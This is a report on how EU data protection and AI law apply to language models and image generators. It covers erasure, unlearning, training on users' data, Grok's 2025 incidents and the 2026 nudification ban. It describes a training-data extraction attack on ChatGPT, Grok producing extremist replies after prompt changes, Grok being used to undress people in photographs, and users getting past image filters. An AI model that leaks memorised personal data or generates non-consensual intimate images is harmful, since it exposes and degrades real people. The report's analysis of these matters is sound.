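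Fine-tuning, which noyb asked for, changes the model's weights. The developer would train the model on examples in which questions about Holmen receive a correct answer or a refusal. Model editing is more targeted. An engineer identifies the weights that most influence a particular statement and calculates a small change that makes the model complete it differently. Both methods can correct the answer to a direct question but leave related answers wrong. A model that now gives Schrems's correct birth date may still calculate his age from the old one, and the change may also alter its answers about other people. The next model will lack the correction unless the developer includes it in training again.

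A correction that holds across many phrasings of a question would be the nearest equivalent to rectification under Article 16. However, OpenAI would have to add another piece of Schrems's personal data to the model to teach it his real birth date. A refusal would better serve someone who wants the chatbot to give no date at all. Fine-tuning also does not prove that the old information has been erased, since it may remain in the weights even when the model no longer repeats it.

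Machine unlearning means training a model to lose specific information. In one common method, the developer reverses the usual training step to make the unwanted text less probable, while training on other text to preserve the model's general abilities. Deeb and Roger tested such methods in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. The model regained 88% of its original accuracy, which it could not have done if it had lost all the facts, since none gave a clue to any other.

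That figure is for facts the model learned in its original training, which is also how a chatbot learns about people from the web. The two researchers found signs that tests overstate how well unlearning works when the facts were added later, by fine-tuning. This may therefore be true of experiments that teach a model about invented people and then remove that information.

Forgotten information can also return by accident. Developers often compress a finished model by storing each weight less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with unlearning methods designed to preserve general abilities, models retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after compression to four bits per weight. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that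 rounding undid most of it. A company that used such a method to comply with an erasure request could therefore undo the erasure later by compressing the model to save money.

Newer methods may do better, but a developer cannot demonstrate erasure just by showing that the model no longer answers a direct question. The developer would also have to try to recover the information from the model and from every compressed or retrained version it releases.

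In full retraining, the developer removes the person's data from the training set and trains a new model from scratch. This reliably removes what the model learned from a given record, but the developer must first find the record, and retraining is far too expensive to repeat for each request.

The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a separate complaint, originally made to the Dutch authority, that shows the difficulty. The complainant had asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used in training. OpenAI replied that its training data are not indexed by person. It said it could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but would miss passages about the person that didn't contain it. It searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing.

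OpenAI also promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The complainant did not respond when the Irish authority asked whether this was satisfactory, so the authority treated the complaint as settled. The promise did not cover models already in use. A filter for an email address would also let through a newspaper article that mentions only the person's name.

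Retraining can also expose other people's data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues varied the personal details in the training data and compared what the resulting models memorised. Removing some people's details could cause a model to memorise other people's. Adding details increased memorisation of other details by as much as 7.5 times. A developer that retrains a model after granting erasure requests therefore has reason to check whether the new model has memorised data about people who made no request.

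Retraining might not help someone in Holmen's position. A model trained without his name could still generate a false story that he committed a crime, because it would have learned the pattern of such stories from articles about real murderers. Retraining can meet a duty to erase what a model learned from a record, but the duty of accuracy also requires controls on the system's output.

### Does a model contain personal data?

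If a model's weights are personal data, even storing a copy of the model counts as processing, and an erasure request can cover the weights. Otherwise, the request can cover only the training data, the stored chats and the outputs.

Hamburg's data protection authority took the second view in a discussion paper of July 2024. It noted that a language model breaks text into fragments called tokens and stores only mathematical relationships between them. A name may be split into several fragments, none of which identifies anyone. The authority concluded that a language model stores no personal data, even if the system around it sometimes outputs personal data. On this view, people's rights apply to the system's inputs and outputs but not to the model. A company may also use a model whose developer broke data protection law in training it, provided the company's own use is lawful.

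Memorisation is hard to explain on this view. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began to produce other text, which they compared with a very large collection of web pages. For about $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text word for word. Of the outputs they tested for personal details, 16.9% contained memorised ones, such as email addresses and phone numbers. The Hamburg authority knew that such attacks existed but doubted their legal relevance, partly because they can require disproportionate effort, though it is hard to call an attack that cost about $200 disproportionate.

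In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous must be decided case by case. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract data about people in the training set directly from it, and also very unlikely that users could obtain such data through their prompts, intentionally or not. Developers must consider all the means that they or anyone else might reasonably use to obtain the data, and must document their assessment.

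In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that whether data are personal depends partly on who holds them. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. As Joshi, Brookes and Young (2026) summarise the ruling, such data are not automatically personal data for every recipient. The same comments could be personal data for the Board, which held the key to the codes, and anonymous for a consultancy that had no means of identifying anyone. The Board still had to inform the shareholders and creditors about who would receive their comments, because the data were personal for the Board when it collected them.

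The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) build on this ruling. They are still a draft, on which the EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026. Under the draft, data are safely anonymous if they contain no combination of details unique to one person, nobody can link them to other data about the same person, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual from them. Data that fail one of these three criteria need further analysis and may still be anonymous.

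The third criterion matters most for AI models because a user can prompt a model with a few facts about a person and obtain new ones. Such an inference is meaningful only if it could affect the person's rights or interests and could not have come from general knowledge. The Board proposes that developers check this by comparing a version made from the full dataset with one made without the person's records. The inference depends on that person's data if only the first version supports it, and comes from patterns among other people if both do.

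Both versions might produce a wrong birth date for Schrems, in which case the error would not show what the model had learned about him. Both might also produce a false story about Holmen committing a murder. But if only the version trained on his data placed him in Trondheim with three sons, it would have learned something about him from that data. Comparing versions of a large model requires training it twice, so developers are unlikely to do this often. When no comparison is possible, the Board allows them to argue that general knowledge could have led to the same inference.

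An inference must also be accurate enough for someone to distinguish the person from others and treat them differently. In one of the Board's examples, an analyst uses a dataset to estimate employees' salaries and gets one right, but cannot tell which, so the technique does not violate the third criterion. The developer of a chatbot that mixes true and invented details about people could use the same reasoning to argue that its weights are anonymous. This argument would get stronger as the chatbot became less reliable about people, even though its answers would breach the accuracy principle more often.

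Other parts of the draft make it hard to claim that a large model is anonymous. If even one person remains identifiable, the developer must treat the whole dataset as containing personal data unless it handles the parts separately. Anonymous data can become personal again as extraction techniques improve, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make those techniques faster and cheaper. It therefore calls periodic reassessment good practice. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer must also consider what all possible recipients could do with them.

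The dispute matters less to Holmen than to someone whose real phone number a model has memorised. On the Hamburg view, that person can have the number deleted from the training data and stored chats if they have grounds for erasure. They can also require the system to stop producing it, for which a dependable filter would be enough. On the Board's view, the number may still be in the weights behind the filter. If the model is not anonymous, Article 17 can require the developer to remove the number, and it has no exception for technical difficulty. Unlearning may not remove the number, and retraining takes months. The Dutch complaint ended with a promise of filtering in future models. This is a workable compromise, but the case ended this way because the complainant stopped replying, and the authority did not rule that the compromise satisfied Article 17.

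*EDPS v SRB* could also divide these duties between companies. A business that downloads a model and cannot realistically extract personal data from it may hold only anonymous data, while the developer, which still has the training set, holds personal data. Under the Board's draft, however, a specialist's abilities count as the business's own if it could easily hire one to extract the data. The draft also treats the model as personal data for the business if the business is likely to pass it on to someone who can identify people. Where the business does hold only anonymous data, a person may have a right to erasure only against the developer, which cannot change the copies others have already downloaded.

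## Training on users' data after release

When people use an AI product, they supply its developer with new training data. The developer collects their posts, chats and ratings, filters them and trains its next model on what remains. Once that model is released, its users produce more data. The behaviour of a released system therefore comes to depend partly on its users, and the GDPR limits what data the developer may collect from them.

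### What users contribute

A model trained on public posts learns how people in a particular country write and what they talk about. Prompts show the developer which tasks people use a chatbot for and where it fails. Ratings are more directly useful because, when users mark one answer as good and another as bad, the developer can train the model to produce more answers like the first.

AI agents also process material that their users did not write. An agent that sorts someone's inbox, for example, reads messages from that person's doctor, sister and employer. If the developer keeps those messages, it can train the next version of the agent on them.

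Most chatbots do not learn during a conversation. Training on users' messages instead changes the next version of the chatbot, for every user. Under the GDPR, this training is a separate purpose, so a company that stores messages to deliver them also needs a legal basis for training on them.

### Meta's plan to train on public posts

In spring 2024 Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that from 26 June it would train its AI models on their public posts. noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries. On 14 June Meta paused the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead authority. Over the following months Meta developed a right to object and technical measures to remove identifying details, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that training would begin on 27 May.

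The plan covered adults' profile pictures, comments, reviews and activity in public groups. It also covered their conversations with Meta's AI, called "flywheel data" in the later judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW published. Meta said it would not use private messages between friends and family.

The association sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied for an injunction on 12 May, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected the application on 23 May, four days before training was due to start. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training its models and that no less intrusive means would work as well, because training needs large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full. It also found that this interest outweighed the users' interests, because the posts were already public,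 Meta had removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and users could object or make their posts private.

The ruling is final, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025), but it settles only the request for an injunction. The court based its decision on a preliminary review, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued a decision*, and full proceedings could still end differently. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) still considers the reasoning an important reference for any company that wants to train AI on its customers' data.

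German regulators were less certain than the ruling suggests. Taylor Wessing wrote at the time that Hamburg's data protection authority had reportedly begun urgent proceedings shortly before the hearing to keep Meta from training on Germans' data for at least three months. Yet facultas (2025), an Austrian legal publisher, reports that the same authority considered the plan lawful at the hearing on 22 May. Hamburg did not stop the training. The Irish authority took no enforcement action either, but it required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working.

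### Grok and the messages agents read

In August 2024 the Irish authority took X, the social network formerly called Twitter, to court over Grok. X agreed to suspend its use of public posts that Europeans made between 7 May and 1 August that year, and made this commitment permanent in September. The commitment did not settle whether X could train on later posts. In April 2025 the authority therefore opened a formal inquiry into whether X had a legal basis for training Grok on Europeans' public posts and had properly informed the people who wrote them.

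The next dispute came in November 2026, when the authority asked X to stop training models on information gathered by its agent, Grok Bot. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, citing Politico, reports that this information included material about other people, that X had already used the material in training, and that X had confirmed the pause.

Less than three weeks later, on 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that it had obtained commitments from several unnamed companies not to train on private communications. It called such training a serious intrusion into the private lives of users and non-users.

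The authority obtained less on special category data, such as health records in a connected app. It told the companies they may not train on this data unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Several promised not to use it at all, but talks on this and other issues continue.

The December statement clearly shows companies what their regulator will tolerate, but it is not a formal decision against a named company, and no court has reviewed it. Under the statement, agents can still read email to carry out their users' instructions, because the authority objected specifically to training.

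### The legitimate interests test

On 4 September 2024, as its court case against X ended, the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) how companies could justify training AI on personal data. It had wanted a common European answer for some time. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out a three-step test for companies that rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis. A company must pass all three steps and document its assessment.

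The company must first identify an interest that is lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. One example from the Board is developing a conversational agent to assist users. Meta could meet this condition because it was developing an existing product for European users. The maker of an email agent could also meet it by stating that it wants the agent to draft better replies. An unspecified interest in future AI products would probably be too vague.

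In the second step, the company must show that the processing is necessary, meaning that it would achieve its purpose and that no less intrusive method would do so just as effectively. The amount of personal data must also be proportionate. If a model trained without personal data would serve the purpose, training on personal data is unnecessary.

The Cologne court accepted Meta's case on this point. noyb had argued that rival developers built better models than Meta's without access to any social network's data. That argument does not prove that a model could learn current European usage equally well from other sources, but it gives reason to ask whether Meta needed the posts of every adult who did not object, even if it needed a large amount of real text.

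Necessity is harder to show for the email agent. The agent must read a message to answer it, but the developer does not have to train on that message afterwards. The developer could generate artificial emails, ask everyone in a conversation for consent, or pay people to write realistic emails. It would have to explain why none of these would work as well.

In the third step, the company weighs its interest against those of the people whose data it uses. The Board looks at how revealing the data are, how many people they concern, whether those people include children, and how the use could affect them. It gives particular weight to whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way. A sentence in a privacy policy does not by itself create that expectation.

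In Meta's favour, it used material that anyone could see, told its users in advance and let them refuse. But a person who posted holiday photographs in 2010 could hardly have expected them to train a language model. The Board also cites a 2023 judgment against Meta in which the Court of Justice of the European Union doubted that "product improvement" could justify the large-scale processing at issue. That case concerned data people had not published, about their activity on other websites and apps, so it counts less against training on public posts.

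Most of the facts that helped Meta don't apply to an email agent. The messages are private, they often contain financial or medical details, and many of the people who wrote them have no relationship with the developer. For systems that adapt to what people tell them, the Board also asks whether the data change the service only for that user or for all customers. Someone who connects an inbox to an agent may well expect it to learn their usual sign-off, but they are less likely to expect their correspondence to change the model that strangers use. On these facts, the Irish authority's position follows readily from the third step.

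A company that would fail this step can add safeguards to change the balance. The Board suggests replacing names and email addresses with invented ones, waiting between collecting data and training on it, and letting people report personal data that a model has memorised. Safeguards count only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so publishing a mandatory privacy notice does not count.

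Special category data need a further justification, because a legitimate interest does not lift the ban on processing them. Public posts often contain such data, such as mentions of a pregnancy or a religious festival. The Cologne court drew on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that the ban applied to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". It reasoned that when a company has not sought out sensitive data about third parties, the ban takes effect only once the person concerned asks for the data to be removed.

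The EDPB has since moved some way towards this view. In its draft Guidelines 03/2026, adopted for consultation on 7 July 2026, it accepts that the 2019 judgment can be relevant when a developer collects special category data incidentally while scraping the web. Each case needs its own analysis, and the developer must take measures to avoid collecting such data and to prevent their spread, which is stricter than waiting for a request.

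The draft guidelines apply the same three steps to developers that scrape personal data from other organisations' websites or reuse a dataset that someone else has scraped. Before scraping, a developer should define precise collection criteria, consider using artificial data, and exclude sites that clearly disallow scraping or by their nature hold certain kinds of data. Afterwards, it should filter the results and, where feasible, replace or anonymise personal data. The developer may not have to notify each person individually if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

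The Board's guidelines, its most detailed advice on AI training, do not cover a company's use of its own data, including training on data from its users. They would apply to a rival that scraped public Facebook pages, but not to Meta's training on the same pages, which is still subject to the GDPR.

### The right to object, and people who never agreed

When a company relies on legitimate interests, Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to the use of their data, but they must give grounds relating to their particular situation. The company must then stop using the data unless it proves compelling grounds that override the person's interests or needs the data for a legal claim. The Board's suggested safeguards include a broader right to opt out before training begins, without giving a reason.

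Users who object before training starts can keep their posts out of the training set. Meta's users had about six weeks to do so between the April announcement and the start of training, and Loschelder advised objecting by 26 May. A later objection can stop further training on a user's posts, but the existing model has already learned from them. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concludes that the right to object becomes largely theoretical at this point, because nobody has an obvious way to extract one person's contribution from a model.

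An objection to training does not undo the effect of a person's data on the model already in use, but it can keep the data out of later versions. A developer that trains a new version every few months must honour the objection each time. To do so, it needs a lasting record of who has objected, which is easier to keep for a company with user accounts than for one that scraped strangers' data.

People also have to know about the training before they can object to it. Suppose a woman emails her brother about a medical diagnosis, and he has connected his inbox to an agent. He accepted the agent's terms, but he cannot consent for her. The developer has not notified her, she may never have heard of it, and she has no account in which to look for an opt-out setting. The GDPR exempts the brother as a private individual, but it still applies to the developer that trains on her message.

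Article 14 would normally require the developer to give her certain information, because it obtained her data from someone else. But to reach her, it would have to collect her contact details from her brother's mail, which would intrude further on her privacy. It could instead try to remove everything written by other people, but her brother's own replies may repeat the diagnosis. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to leave private correspondence out of training, and the Irish authority secured this exclusion.

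Public posts raise a smaller version of the same difficulty. A user can object to training on her own posts, but a friend's public comment may still mention her by name. Removing names helps, but readers may still recognise her from other details in the comment.

### When a developer trained a model unlawfully

If a developer had no legal basis for its training, the authority must decide what happens to the finished model. It can fine the company, restrict the processing or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, the Board accepts that an authority may order the company to erase the whole dataset or even the model itself, if this is proportionate. The authority may consider whether retraining would solve the problem, what that would cost and how serious the breach was.

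The Board distinguishes three scenarios based on whether personal data remain in the model and who uses the model. European authorities disagree on whether models retain personal data.

| Scenario | Effect on later use of the model |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data and its developer uses it | The authority decides case by case. If the developer relies on legitimate interests for the later use, the original breach weighs against it. |
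| The model retains personal data and another company deploys it | The authority examines each company separately, including whether the deploying company checked how the developer had trained the model. |
| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it | The GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, so the original breach does not affect it. The GDPR still applies to any new personal data that users enter. |

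The first scenario would apply to X if the Irish authority found that X had unlawfully trained a model on Grok Bot's data and that the model still contained some of that data. X could not then defend the model simply by pointing out that it had stopped collecting such data. An order to delete the data would also prevent X from using it in the deployed model.

In the third scenario, the authority can still punish the unlawful training, even though the developer may go on selling the model once it is anonymous. The developer must prove that the model is anonymous. National law may add further limits. The Board points to an Italian rule that forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection law.

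The second scenario matters to the many businesses that build on someone else's model. The travel agency with a hotel chatbot did not choose the training data, but it must be able to show that its own processing is lawful. The Board expects such a company to make an appropriate assessment before it deploys the model. The company should find out where the training data came from, including whether it was obtained through a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found that the developer broke the law, in which case the company cannot plausibly say it did not know.

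This check must be more thorough when the risk to the people whose data went into the model is higher. A chatbot limited to hotels is unlikely to disclose a stranger's address, but a service that answers questions about named individuals could easily do so. The deploying company should also consider whether the developer has added filters to prevent disclosure. Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Act must declare that their systems comply with EU data protection law. An authority may take this declaration into account, but the Board does not treat it as conclusive.

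Official findings offer companies little guidance so far. A business using Meta's model can cite the Cologne ruling, but that ruling is only preliminary. The Garante's finding against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, no longer stands. Most companies will therefore depend on what their model's developer tells them about its training data. A prudent company will ask for that account in writing and check again when the developer changes the model.

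### What the data Omnibus would change

The European Commission's data Omnibus of November 2025 would add provisions on AI to the GDPR. Its proposed Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, and a separate exception would cover special category data remaining in training sets. In February 2026 the EU's data protection bodies supported Article 88c, provided that legislators added safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026).

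Member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were at first more hostile. In comments collected in the Council's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Latvia objected that a rule for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality. By 15 April the Council had rejected the article outright in its draft, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. Disagreement delayed a vote planned for 29 June, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes. But Ireland then took over the Council's rotating presidency and revived the article as Article 88bis. On 21 October the governments agreed on a negotiating position that included it.

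*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Council's version, under which companies could process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. They would have to apply safeguards and respect the right to object in Article 21, whatever their legal basis. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, which Article 21 does not give.

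Companies could not deliberately collect special category data for training. If they found that such data had been included incidentally, they would have to delete them. If deletion were technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

The main dispute is whether the new article would keep the third step of the test, the balancing of interests. Cornelißen believes it would, because the article refers to the existing legal basis, which includes that step. noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would instead presume that a company's interest prevails whenever it uses data "in the context of AI". noyb warns that this would cover old chats and people who have never been customers of an AI company, and that the added safeguards only repeat existing duties.

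Cornelißen's reading fits the reference to Article 6 better. On that reading, the Irish authority could still forbid training on private messages, because the senders' interests would outweigh the developer's. But the risk noyb has identified is real, because a company could argue in court that legislators would not have written a special article for AI if they had meant to leave the balance unchanged. An explicit statement that the balancing test still applies in full would remove much of this uncertainty.

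Supporters want the rule because companies already rely on legitimate interests for training, and the legality of doing so is disputed. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published on the blog Truth on the Market, recommended adopting both Article 88c and the exception for incidental special category data. Opponents doubt that Europeans would benefit. noyb expects the largest American companies to gain most, since they hold the most data, and criticises the Commission for not assessing the effect on fundamental rights. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) sets out teachers' unions' objections to the use of students' and educators' data.

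The Council's position would also change two other rules that matter to AI companies. Data with names replaced by codes would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people, much as the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB*. Companies would have to report a data breach to the authority only if it was likely to put people's rights at high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

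None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI article. Both accounts could be correct, since Cornelißen reports that Germany's main complaint about the package was its weak protection of trade secrets. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) noted that the European Parliament still had no position in late October. Parliament expects to adopt one in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. Until the EU adopts that text and it takes effect, companies that train on their users' data must meet the existing test.

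## Grok's changing rules and the ban on intimate images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained its chatbot Grok partly on X users' public posts, but Grok's best-known failures followed changes to its instructions and features. Grok replies publicly on X when users mention its account. In May and July 2025, xAI traced off-topic and extremist answers to changes in the text Grok received alongside users' questions. That December, a new feature let users edit photographs of other people, and many used it to make those people appear undressed.

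### xAI's account of the 2025 episodes

Early on 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. When asked about a baseball player's salary, for example, it explained the claim and an anti-apartheid song, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The answers stopped within hours. xAI said someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

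xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but it admitted that the change had bypassed it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported. It promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also began publishing its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change, according to IT-Online. The company had blamed an unauthorised prompt change for another episode in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out, so the review process had apparently failed twice in three months.

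On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed its own software update. In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company said the fault was in code "upstream" of the bot and was independent of the underlying language model. It said outdated code had made Grok susceptible for 16 hours to the views in users' posts, including extremist ones.

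Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a more detailed explanation from xAI. The company ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time to find the cause of the problem, and identified three instructions: to be frank and not fear offending "people who are politically correct"; to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering; and to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. If a post was extremist, an answer in the same tone was likely to be extremist too.

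None of these instructions mentions Hitler or Jews, so a reviewer might have approved them. Testing the new prompt on hostile threads would have been a better check than reading it. xAI also explained the trigger better than the underlying weakness. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised, because developers first train such models on unfiltered online data (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). A model with stronger training against hate speech might have followed the same instructions and produced only rude jokes.

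EU data and AI law barely applied to either episode. None of the AI Act's prohibitions covered extremist text, and its duties on transparency and general-purpose models did not yet apply. Grok was not a high-risk system, so it did not matter whether a prompt change was a substantial modification. The GDPR applied only to answers about identifiable living people.

### The image-editing feature

xAI introduced Grok's picture-editing tool on X in late December 2025. A user could ask Grok to change a photograph that somebody else had posted, and Grok would publish the result on X. Many users asked it to remove women's clothes or put them in bikinis. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* describes an "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools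 takes effect* (2026), users generated thousands of nude images, some of them of minors.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate shows that the feature routinely produced sexualised images, but it does not measure how many showed real people undressed without consent, because the group included images of people in swimwear or underwear and did not examine users' requests.

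On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then misuse the tool, but the misuse continued. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X could have tested and applied this restriction before launch.

### What the GDPR required

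A generated image of a recognisable person is personal data even though the nudity is invented. ChatGPT's false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen could likewise be personal data.

X's European company helps decide how Grok processes pictures on the platform, so it is a controller for at least part of that processing and needs a legal basis for it. A person whom Grok undresses in a picture has not consented, and X could hardly rely on legitimate interests, since her interest in not appearing naked before strangers outweighs any interest in offering the edit. She can also demand that X erase the image. A user who publishes such an image to an unlimited audience cannot rely on the GDPR's exemption for purely personal activity.

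Two other GDPR duties apply before anyone complains. Article 25, on which the Garante based its demand for age checks in ChatGPT, would require X to block requests to undress people in photographs. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The controller must review the assessment when the risk changes. Adding a button that lets anyone edit a stranger's photograph changes the risk, even if the model stays the same.

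Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a formal inquiry into these images on 17 February 2026, separate from its 2025 inquiry into training on users' posts. The new inquiry covers X's legal basis, its compliance with the GDPR's basic principles, the design of the service and the impact assessment. If the regulator finds a breach, it can fine X and order changes to the feature. The European Commission had opened its own case in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

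Victims often have to find the images before they can use their rights under the GDPR. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to such material, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in Parliament. Some of these links came from "gateway" pages, which display a politician's biography or portrait beside a link to an undressing tool, and from search results for pages that may no longer exist. The researchers found manipulated images that were still online for eight members, all women.

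Shultz and colleagues also criticise EU law for setting no fixed deadline for removing such images, whereas new American and British rules require removal within 48 hours. A deadline would shorten the harm, but people could still use the tools to make more images.

### Why the AI Act had no ban

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibited eight practices when the Act became law in 2024, as Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains. The closest to a ban on fake intimate images was the ban on manipulative systems, which protects people whose own behaviour a system distorts. A woman shown in a fake nude image is harmed without being manipulated into doing anything.

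The Act treated deepfakes mainly as a problem of deception and required labels for them. A label can show viewers that an image is fake, but it does not restore the victim's privacy. Other EU laws focused on people who make or share such images. For example, a 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise the sharing of manipulated intimate images without consent.

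The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the AI Omnibus did not contain a ban either. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) credits the European Parliament with introducing it during negotiations with the Council. But EU governments had already added a ban to their draft position in March 2026, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the Omnibus (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries' position*). The negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

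### What the new ban covers

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the AI Omnibus, adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. Both cover "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of certain AI systems.

Point (ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". It applies when the person has not given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to the generation or manipulation itself, so agreeing to pose for the original photograph is not enough.

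Point (bb) concerns systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as defined in Directive 2011/93/EU. It has no exception for consent and does not require the child to be identifiable. The only exception is where "a 'without right' defence applies under national law", for example when police produce material for an investigation. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, also mention legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban. Safety testers still need to check national law before they try to make a model produce such material.

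The recitals define intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. They exclude realistic pictures of partly undressed people that show no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Many of the bikini pictures that Grok generated would therefore fall outside point (ba), although the GDPR would still apply. Point (ba) also does not cover cartoonish images, images of impossible bodies, or edits that do not increase exposure or change the sexual content, such as brightening an existing nude photograph.

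The two prohibitions bind providers and deployers differently. A provider may not release a system intended to make the prohibited material. It may not release a general tool either if two conditions are both met:

- The tool's design, training, capabilities or user-facing functions make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.
- The tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

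A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A design studio that uses a poorly protected image tool for advertisements does not break it, even if the tool accidentally produces a nude image. The Act also exempts purely personal use, so the ban does not cover a teenager at home who uses a tool to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image. The classmate would have to rely on criminal law and their own legal claims.

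### When safeguards are weak or get worse

A general image tool can fall under the ban even if its provider never wanted anyone to make nude images with it. A tool that undresses people whenever users ask in ordinary language would clearly meet the first condition, though a single result that nobody can reproduce would not be enough. If the tool's only protection is a line in the terms of use, it would probably meet the second condition too, because the provider must have safeguards that work.

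It is less clear how well the safeguards must work. The binding article requires safeguards "to reliably prevent" the material. The recitals are more lenient, accepting state-of-the-art measures that demonstrably prevent it or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. No filter catches every attempt, so reading the article to require perfection would ban almost every capable image generator. But recitals cannot override an article, and a provider whose filter often fails would have little chance of showing that it is reliable.

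A provider that runs a model on its own website can combine refusal training with filters and abuse detection. A developer that releases a model's weights cannot enforce a filter on somebody else's computer, so it relies more on safeguards built in during training. The recitals therefore make the required corrections depend partly on how the developer distributes the system. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover misuse of open-weight models more fully. The ban already covers someone who turns such a model into an undressing app and puts it on the market, because that person becomes the provider of a system with a prohibited purpose.

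An image tool that complied when it was released can stop complying in several ways.

| What changes | Consequence under the ban |
|---|---|
| The provider adds a button for editing uploaded photographs | Intimate images of real people become easier to foresee, and a filter designed for text requests may no longer be adequate |
| The provider loosens the system prompt or the image filter | The tool may lose the safeguard that kept it lawful |
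| Users find a phrase that gets past the filter | The provider must correct the misuse once it observes it or receives a report |
| Better safeguards become standard in the industry | An unchanged tool may fall behind the state of the art |

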